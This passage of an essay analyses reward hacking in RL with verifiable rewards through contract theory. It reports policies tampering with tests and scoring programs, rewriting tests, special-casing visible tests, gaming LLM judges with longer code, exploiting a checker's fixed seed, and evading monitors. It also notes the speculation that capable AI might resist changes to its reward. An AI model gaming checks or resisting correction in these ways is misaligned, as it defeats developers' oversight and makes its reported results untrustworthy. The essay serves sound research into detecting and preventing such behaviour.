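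These results cover tasks that Luna could already solve, and another language model decided which passes were cheats. On the SETA tasks, attacks without help still succeeded 35.1 per cent of the time after repair, down from 90.1 per cent. The researchers haven't trained a policy on the repaired checkers, and a policy in training would make far more attempts on each checker than the three they made.

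The last column is the least reassuring, because it shows that much of the repaired checkers' protection came from hiding their code. Opus 5 beat them 12.1 per cent of the time when it couldn't read the code and 63.1 per cent when it could.

### Keeping the terms secret

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended not telling civil service candidates which part of the syllabus their examination would cover, arguing that they would then have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when an employer gains from this kind of secrecy.

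In this model, an agent has two tasks and finds one easier, but only the agent knows which. The harder task is λ times as burdensome per unit of effort. The principal wants both done and can measure both. If the principal publishes equal rates of pay, the agent does only the easier task. No menu of published contracts can ensure that the agent works on both tasks, whichever one the agent finds easier. So the principal keeps the agent uncertain about the rates by tossing a coin to decide which task will pay more. A risk-averse agent then splits effort between the tasks so that their pay depends less on the coin toss.

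In the simplest version only the winning task earns anything. If the agent works on both tasks at all, then

effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = ln λ ÷ (r × bonus rate),

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the bonus rate is 1. With r at 4, the agent puts in 0.23 units on the easier task and 0.19 on the harder one. With r at 1 the split is 0.31 to 0.12, and once r drops below about 0.4 the agent abandons the harder task.

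An agent who doesn't mind risk cares only about average pay, and on average the coin gives both tasks the same rate, so this kind of secrecy doesn't change the agent's choices. A policy trained to raise its average reward is in roughly the same position, so a developer can't expect randomly varying the weights on different tests to make it more thorough on its own.

Hidden tests can still work because a policy can't special-case an input it doesn't know. Suppose the leap-year checker draws three years at random from the 400-year cycle for every attempt. A program that looks up its answers in a table of three years will almost never pass. But the every-fourth-year program fails only if the draw includes one of the three exceptional century years, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Hiding the tests removes the reward for special-casing, though it rarely catches this honest mistake.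 A deliberate test on 1900 is far better at catching it.

Two results from earlier sections fit this account. Renaming the trains stopped a policy from learning to list them. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse at the honest tasks. Hiding tests also withholds information that an honest programmer would use.

Hiding the tests may also become less effective during training. Each reward reveals a little about the tests, so a policy trained repeatedly against the same hidden suite can learn to favour whatever passes without ever seeing the suite. Fresh inputs prevent this only if they are unpredictable. In one of Rajan's attacks, the task was to decode data stored in DNA, and the checker generated its "random" data from a fixed seed. The attacker had read the checker and used the seed to generate the same data.

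Ederer and colleagues mention another advantage that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. If measuring every task is expensive, the principal can save money by measuring a random selection. A developer with a slow test suite can similarly save time by running a random selection of the tests, though this makes the reward noisier.

### Adding judgment to measurement

Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on management's opinion of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) adds a bonus of this kind to Baker's model.

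In the first numerical example of Baker's theory, the measure overstated the value of effort in one state and understated it in the other, so even the best bonus rate secured only 80 per cent of the attainable surplus. If a supervisor can see the true value and the principal also pays 0.5 for each unit of it, the best rate on the measure falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The agent then puts in 1.1 units of effort in one state and 0.7 in the other, and the share rises to 95 per cent. If the principal instead paid the full value based on the supervisor's report and nothing on the measure, the share would be 100 per cent.

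Firms can't usually go that far, because no court can enforce a bonus that rests on an opinion. The firm can always say that the worker did badly and keep the money. It will pay only if continuing the relationship is worth more to it than the bonus. Baker and colleagues conclude that a firm's promise of a judged bonus isn't credible if the objective measure is nearly perfect, because the firm could manage well enough without the worker's trust. In other cases, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable and the promise easier to keep.

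None of this constrains a developer much, because the training software applies whatever reward the developer decides on, so the policy doesn't have to trust anyone. Getting accurate judgments is harder. The main version of the model assumes that the supervisor sees the worker's true contribution, but a developer who needs millions of judgments has to get them from another AI model.

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses such judgments in two places. First, before training, an agent explores each task's code and tests and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. On tasks labelled by people, the version that could see the reference solution had an F1 score of 91 out of 100 for clarity but only 81 for the match between tests and instructions. False alarms and misses both lower the F1 score. Removing the tasks the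 agent flagged improved the trained model's results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Many of the tasks no attempt had solved turned out to be faulty rather than hard.

The second kind of judgment concerns how the policy produced a patch. The team first reviewed its policy's runs for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. The average pass rate was 59.99 per cent.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Difference from average (points) |
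|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's version history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Writing the patch with the checker in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
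| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |

The team had already removed later commits from the version histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It interprets the five negative figures as a sign that such measures had removed most of the benefit of those shortcuts. That may be so, but an agent might also tamper mainly on tasks it can't solve, in which case the pass rate would be low even if tampering helped.

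During training, a monitor checked the record of every run, including its commands, network access and edited files, against a list of forbidden patterns, and the software reduced the reward if any matched. After each stretch of training, an agent reviewed a sample of runs for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the list. This resembles a second scheme that Baker and colleagues analysed, in which the firm looks at how a worker achieved a measured result before deciding how much to pay for it.

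On average over three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed using a listed shortcut fell from 28.57 per cent without the monitor to 0.56 per cent with it. Clean passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have preferred the policy that cheated.

### How a judge becomes another measure to game

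The fall to 0.56 per cent is imperfect evidence that the policy stopped cheating, because the same monitor both set the penalty and counted the hacks. The policy may instead have learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. The regular search for new tricks makes this less likely, as does the rise in clean passes, though the monitor also determined which passes were clean. Verdicts from a separate reviewer would be better evidence, provided they never affected the reward.

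The Qwen Team did catch policies gaming its judges in another experiment. Tests can't check whether a web page's layout looks right, so the team had language models score the source code and screenshots against a detailed checklist. Policies trained on these scores wrote increasingly long code, because length raised the score. In Baker's terms, the judge had put weight on an activity with no value. The team replaced it with a judge that clicks buttons and fills in forms on the page in a browser, then scores what happened. Code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

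The checklist judge had ranked eight models much as people did beforehand, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of 15,698 individual comparisons, though ties may account for some of that low figure. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide errors that matter in training, because GRPO compares single outputs rather than whole models.

A judge's usefulness also depends on how accurately it grades the particular outputs that training favours. The model that accepted a lone "{" as an answer to a mathematics problem had been more accurate than its predecessor on ordinary answers. The supervisor at Lincoln Electric has an advantage here, because a few workers trying to impress a manager search for weaknesses much less thoroughly than a training run does.

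### Weaker and mixed incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom advised weakening the incentive on what can be measured if it draws effort away from what can't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this to AI with the example of a self-driving car. Speed is easy to reward and courtesy to other drivers is not, so the designer may have to reward speed less than would otherwise be best.

Under GRPO, shrinking the reward has no effect, but a developer can raise the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which a policy can rewrite its own test. The policy cheated more than 96 per cent of the time at each of the three penalty strengths they tried, including zero. They explain that the penalty compares the two models one word-fragment at a time, and a solution with a rewritten test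 can consist almost entirely of fragments that the reference model would also have written. A stronger penalty might have worked, but in their story-writing experiment the strongest one they tried already held back progress on the task.

What did work was a second reward. Their method trains another model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations, and the reward becomes

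reward = checker's verdict (0 or 1) × discriminator's estimate that the output is a demonstration.

An output that fails the checker still gets no reward. Among outputs that pass, those that resemble the demonstrations get more reward. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so if a trick becomes common in the policy's outputs but is rare in the demonstrations, the discriminator soon learns to use it to distinguish the two.

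An ideal discriminator's estimate for an output is

p(demonstration) ÷ [p(demonstration) + p(policy)],

where the two terms are the probabilities of that output among the demonstrations and among the policy's outputs. In this experiment 10 per cent of the demonstrations were themselves cheats. Suppose cheats make up 90 per cent of the policy's passing outputs. Treating all cheats as alike, the estimate is 0.1 for a cheat and 0.9 for an honest solution. In a group with one of each and two failures, the cheat's advantage under GRPO changes from +1 to about −0.40, and the honest solution's rises from +1 to about +1.72.

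In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell and ended at 1 per cent. That is lower than the formula predicts, since an ideal discriminator would stop discouraging cheats once they made up 10 per cent of the outputs, the same share as in the demonstrations. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as when the researchers trained a policy on the true reward.

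GRPO may undo this protection on hard problems. If the cheat is the only output in a group of four to pass, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the cheat an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had earned the full reward. The policy in this experiment could solve many of the puzzles honestly, so such groups were probably less of a problem than they would be on tasks a policy can barely solve.

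Damani and colleagues also applied the method to fixing bugs, using 22,000 fixes by human programmers as demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. A policy trained only on test results also became more accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program.

The method needs a good supply of demonstrations, which for Countdown-Code came from another language model. Training is less stable because the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other. The developer also has to choose what to show the discriminator. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, which made the length of the policy's stories swing up and down. It did better with summaries of plot, style and tone, but choosing what goes into the summary is a way of deciding what to measure, and the demonstrations were supposed to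 make that decision unnecessary.

### Terms that nobody writes down

Human contracts work despite their gaps because much of what binds the parties isn't in the document. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from an earlier paper on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker with the same contract would walk round the vase. The worker knows that a court, an employer or the neighbours would treat breaking it as wrong, and might also feel guilty. Lawyers call this kind of unwritten obligation an implied term. Many legal systems also imply a duty of good faith, which forbids following the letter of an agreement to defeat its purpose.

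A list of such terms would be as impossible to complete as the contract, so the two authors don't propose giving a machine one. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody may care about the vase, but the patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. The two authors think the machine needs to be able to predict what the community would condemn in a given situation, and needs something that makes it weigh that prediction against an action.

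They wrote this in 2018, when a robot that knew about vases and patients was a distant prospect. Language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people condemn, so the first requirement is much closer to being met. A model can usually explain why a programmer shouldn't delete a failing test. RLVR leaves out the second requirement, because the checker gives the same reward whether or not the policy did something that people would condemn.

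Stating the intention in the prompt sometimes works very well with finished models, as the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench did for GPT-5 on short programming puzzles. During training, this is much less effective. Damani and colleagues told every policy to "correct the buggy code and not rewrite everything from scratch", but the one trained on test results alone rewrote it anyway. The Countdown-Code prompt asked for the original test file back unchanged, and policies still hacked. Hu and colleagues' policies also hacked under an explicit ban, though later and less.

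A finished model follows instructions because earlier training rewarded it for doing so. If the current reward ignores an instruction, breaches that earn reward become more likely, and the habit of following instructions weakens. The ignored instruction is much like a contract term that no court will enforce, except that a person may still honour such a term out of conscience or concern for reputation. So in training, stated intent can guide the policy's first attempts and give a judge a standard to apply, but some part of the reward has to depend on it.

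### Changing the contract as the policy improves

Parties to a long contract often agree to settle some matters later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this planned renegotiation among the reasons for leaving a contract incomplete, and compare it to a designer's plan to revise a reward. In human contracts, the agent can hold out for payment before accepting new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a very capable AI system might likewise resist a change to its reward. For current RLVR, however, the main difficulties are finding the gaps in the checker and writing the revisions.

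The Qwen Team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve, so checkers have to develop along with them. The paper's best evidence is the training run without a monitor, in which the pass rate stayed high but the share of clean passes dropped sharply late in training. The repair loop on Terminal-Bench supports the same view. With the code visible, Opus 5 succeeded in 76.8 per cent of attacks after two rounds of repairs, 67.0 per cent after ten and 63.1 per cent after fifteen. The repairs kept helping, but by less per round after the tenth.

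The Qwen Team's conclusion goes further than the evidence if it is taken as a general law. Zhang, for instance, found no increase in false positives under a fixed, leaky test suite. A better policy also has less need to game the tests on tasks it can solve legitimately. The conclusion is most plausible for agents with many tools and hard tasks, which is the setting the Qwen Team works in.

Every test or pattern added to a checker can reject honest work, as most of the tests in Rajan's first loop would have done. Revision also makes progress harder to track, since a policy's measured hack rate can rise simply because the new monitor detects more hacks. A developer who has kept the old runs can correct for this by rescoring them with the new checker.

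The developer also needs a way to learn which terms the contract is missing. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 per cent of the replies were negative, 3.5 per cent were positive and the rest were neutral, since satisfied engineers mostly just ask for the next thing. Training on these labels improved the team's models on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The team chose not to train a reward model to imitate the engineers' reactions, because it expected a stronger policy to learn to exploit the reward model too.

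## Are verifiable rewards really verified?

Developers call these rewards "verifiable" even when they have to repair the checkers repeatedly. The term comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of openly published language models, and it originally covered much less than it does today. Lambert and colleagues replaced the model that predicts human raters' preferences with a "verification function", which gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

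They called a task verifiable if a simple program could confirm its outcome. Most of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were either mathematics problems, for which the reward function compared the final answer with a stored one, or instructions with a condition that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. They left "more complex verifiers", such as running code, to future work. They also found that training could optimize these rewards too far. As they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, average scores across their benchmarks usually fell.

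The term soon widened. A month later, *SmolTulu* (2024) described the rewards as based on "ground truth outcomes" and listed programming among the suitable domains. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives what is now the usual definition, which covers both answer checkers and test suites. The stored answer to an arithmetic problem is the correct one unless somebody recorded it wrongly, whereas a test suite covers only a sample of what a program should do.

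### Four questions about a pass

A developer who treats a passing output as good work assumes that the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the check run as its developer wrote it, without tampering?
2. Does the output satisfy the check?
3. Does satisfying the check guarantee that the output meets the written specification?
4. Does the specification express what the developer wanted?

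A coding task might be to write a function that sorts customers' names alphabetically, with a checker that tries it on three short lists of first names that all start with capital letters. A mathematics task might be to solve √(x + 2) = x, with 2 as the stored answer.

| Question | Sorting function, three tests | Equation, stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering? | Assumed, unless the tests run out of the policy's reach | Nearly certain, since the policy submits only text |
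| Output satisfies the check? | Settled for the three lists | Settled, if the checker reads the right number |
| Check guarantees the specification? | Assumed for every other list | Settled, if the stored answer is right |
| Specification expresses what was wanted? | Assumed | Assumed |

A checker can't detect its own replacement, because a disabled test suite returns the same 1 as a working one. The three lists also don't include a name typed in lowercase, such as "adam". Many programming languages sort text by character codes, which put every capital letter before every lowercase one, so a function that uses this order passes the tests but breaks the instruction by putting "adam" after "Zoe". A function that sorts full names by first name arguably follows the instruction, but the developer may have wanted them sorted by surname.

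Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x + 2 = x², which has the roots 2 and −1, but only 2 solves the original equation. Suppose the policy keeps the larger root without checking either. Its answer is right and meets the specification, which asked for a solution. But the same method fails on √(x + 2) = −x, which leads to the same two roots and has the answer −1. A developer who set the first equation as an exercise in reasoning wanted a method that works on both.

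In software, unwritten expectations may cause more problems than missing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the maintainers in METR's study rejected a much larger share of passing patches than the *TestJack* audit showed to be wrong, though the models were different and some of the rejected patches didn't work.

### Is a pass true enough for training?

Zhang writes that RLVR treats a pass as ground truth. The practical case for this is that it works. RLVR raised the score of Lambert and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, though their 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls their small RLVR stage a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. According to Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, AI systems also learn to write machine-checked proofs through reinforcement learning,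 and AI has now solved problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) extends the argument to language models that grade outputs against a list of criteria, and claims that training is robust to their grading mistakes. It does not identify which mistakes cause which results, though the contrast between random and systematic errors suggests that the type of mistake matters a lot.

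The argument from results is good, but it concerns averages. Training uses thousands of verdicts, so it can still work when some are false, as long as the outputs that pass are better overall than those that fail and no single trick comes to dominate. Someone deciding whether to use a particular program needs the verdict on that program to be true. The word "verified" makes it easy to confuse a checker that is reliable enough for training with one that is right about a particular program.

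*The Verification Horizon* takes the opposite position, that every checker is a proxy for human intent and "never the intent itself". People leave much of what they want unstated, and they often can't state it until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The Qwen Team adds that a good checker would need to be scalable enough for training, faithful to intent and robust against exploitation, and that most methods manage two of these. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't review millions of outputs. AI judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable. The Qwen Team considers unit tests scalable and "relatively robust" but says they cover little of the intent. Even "robust" seems generous for tests that an agent can delete or stop early.

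All measurements are proxies, so knowing that a checker is one doesn't help a developer decide how much to worry. The stored answer covers everything the equation task requires as written, while the three test lists cover very little of what the sorting function must do.

### What correct verdicts can hide

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a checker's results even if the checker never makes a mistake. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR works but that many reported gains in reasoning are provisional. They give three reasons: some comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the untrained one, some models stop admitting when they don't know an answer, and some test problems leaked into earlier training data.

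Their evidence on admitting ignorance comes from factual questions. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, they were about equally accurate (17.4 and 17.1 per cent). Counting only correct answers would show an improvement that came largely from guessing.

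A pass/fail reward encourages guessing. If the policy has a probability p of being right, a guess gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0. Suppose a group contains one correct guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". Under GRPO, the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong guesses. If the developer gave it a reward of 0.3, its advantage would be about −0.06, compared with −0.80 for a wrong guess. Guessing would then have the higher expected reward only when p was above 0.3.

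But the reward may not be the whole cause. A third model of that size, trained only to imitate a reasoning model's solutions, left just 76 questions unanswered, though it may have inherited its tendency to answer from the model it imitated, which had gone through RLVR. DeepSeek R1 also answered far more questions than its predecessor V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both answered (34.6 against 27.5 per cent), and its confidence matched its accuracy better. Tu and colleagues accept that these problems are neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

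They also reran published tests under uniform conditions. The largest change was in one small model's score on the 2024 AIME contest, which fell from 46.7 to 30.9. The results as a whole are less damning, since 8 of the 14 published scores were higher than the rerun and 6 were lower. These comparisons show that scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test, but not how much of any model's gain over its starting point was real, because they compare a trained model with itself.

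The harder dispute is whether RLVR teaches a model anything or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In studies that give the starting model many attempts per problem, it often catches up with the trained model, which favours the second view. But counting a problem as solved if any attempt ends in the right answer includes lucky answers, which accumulate with more attempts. Tu and colleagues note that the advantage of RLVR often grows when researchers also require valid working. They also cite long training runs that reached solutions the starting model didn't find by repeated sampling, so the evidence is mixed.

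They propose that every claimed gain should come with equal numbers of attempts, at least three runs, figures for unanswered questions and confidence, and a screen for leaked problems, none of which would be provided by repairing the checker.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem (1953) as independent support for its view that no perfect checker is possible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

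The sorting task shows why. Suppose a program D could always decide whether another program sorts every list correctly. Then D could also solve a problem known to be impossible:

1. Take any program Q.
2. Write a new program that first runs Q, ignores whatever Q returns, and then sorts its list by a method known to be right.
3. If Q eventually stops, the new program sorts every list. If Q runs for ever, it sorts none.
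4. D's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether Q stops.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every Q, so D can't exist.

This is a statement about all programs at once. Programmers can still prove that a particular sorting function is correct, and have done so for many. The statement also allows a checker that is never wrong but leaves some programs undecided. For instance, a checker could accept only programs that come with a valid proof, which would exclude some correct programs but never let a wrong one through.

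Limits on inputs and running time can also make it possible to test a program on every input. If a leap-year function only has to handle the years 1 to 9999 and must answer each within a second, a checker can try all 9,999. The theorem is even less relevant to ordinary answer checkers, which compare two numbers and don't judge programs.

Most importantly, Rice's theorem is not about intent. Even if an algorithm could decide every property of every program, the developer who forgot to mention surnames would still get a list sorted by first name. The theorem supports the Qwen Team only on the narrow point that no automatic checker can determine, for every program, whether it meets its specification. The team's argument about unstated wishes gets no support from the theorem, but is sound without it.

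### Replacing the tests with a proof

A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for a program, the proof checker, to confirm every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well and that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In RLVR, the reward would be 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

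For the sorting function, a proof would cover every possible list, not just three, but somebody has to define "sorts". A first attempt might require each name in the output to come no later than the next one. It is easy to prove that a function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer then rules out that function by requiring the output to contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. But if "later" refers to character codes, a function can be proved to meet both requirements even though it puts "adam" after "Zoe".

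Formal mathematics has similar problems. Lean, a widely used proof language, defines division by zero as zero so that every division has a value. The claim "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is therefore provable in Lean, with x = 0, although it is false in ordinary mathematics. A translator who forgets to exclude zero from an exercise about fractions may produce a statement that is false or much easier than the original. Contradictory premises are worse because any conclusion follows from them. If a statement assumes that x is both above 3 and below 2, a policy can prove it and collect the reward without working on the intended problem.

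In training, a statement with contradictory premises would act like a missing unit test, because the same empty proof would be rewarded every time. A developer can check for contradictory premises automatically by having a model try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. If the premises are consistent but the statement differs from the intended one, finding the error takes a reader who knows what the author meant.

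In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to check. Lean's own checker and independent ones accepted the proof. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* (2026) reports that the Lean community also confirmed that the formal theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. People could check the match because the statement is short and mathematicians have long agreed on it. New software has no standard statement to match. Metz points out that somebody must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

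Proof checkers can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. While examining objections, Kumar found that the same method made Lean accept a plain falsehood, from which any statement can be proved. This happened because Lean had skipped a check for one kind of data type, and its developers released a fix the day they received a short example, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report.

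A policy trained against the faulty version could have used that one trick on every problem, and training seems most likely to amplify tricks that work so widely. Running several proof checkers makes such a trick much less likely to succeed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

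### Proofs about 123 libraries

Formal proofs of software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

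Each fuzz test has an entry point, a piece of code that passes arbitrary data to the library. Passing the test shows only that the inputs it tried caused no crash. Claude turned the tests into formal specifications and proved them for every input up to a size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The number of possible inputs of that size is 2 to the power of about 500 million, too many to test. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory.

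The guarantee has several edges:

- It covers crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the code itself tests as it runs). An image decoder that turned every photograph into a blank rectangle could satisfy it.
- A larger file falls outside it.
- It applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, in a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different.

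Within those limits, the proofs also cover the inputs that a test suite would leave untried. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which limited Claude's freedom to choose something easy to prove. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that when AI also writes the specification, developers may feel safer than they are. The danger would be greater in RLVR, because a policy rewarded for proving its own specifications could write trivial ones, just as one of the Countdown-Code models changed the target number to one it could reach.

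Logic bugs are probably the flaws that a no-crash proof misses most often. In a logic bug, software breaks a rule about its own behaviour without crashing. Programmers often don't write these rules down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs. Claude Mythos 5 was given the faulty code and had to find an input that exposed the bug, using one of several methods.

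| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model's help | 0 | 1 |

The model found nearly every bug when it was told which rule the software broke, and still found about half without being told. This suggests that the hard part was working out what the software was supposed to do. The comparison overstates that difficulty a little, because naming the broken rule also points to where the bug is. The model may also have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data, though that would have helped it in both cases.

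### What a court would verify

A court is like a proof checker, though with more discretion. It decides whether the facts satisfy the terms of a contract, not whether the contract was wise or gave the parties what they had hoped for. If the power plant in Hart's example sued over high-ash coal and lost, the ruling would establish that the coal met the contract, but the coal would still be just as expensive to burn.

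Courts go further than checkers in interpreting a specification. A judge can read "pure" in light of what both parties knew the coal was for, and can add implied terms. The code reviewer that inferred unwritten rules did something comparable. But a court will not treat a wish as a term if the plant never expressed it and the mine had no reason to guess it.

Judges usually give reasons, so a reader can see which terms the court applied and to which facts. The proofs of the 123 libraries also show what they cover, because each theorem states its property, inputs and assumptions. An RLVR reward is only a number. If developers had to attach a similar statement to the sorting function's reward, it would say that the function returned the expected order for three lists of capitalised first names, assuming that nothing interfered with the tests.
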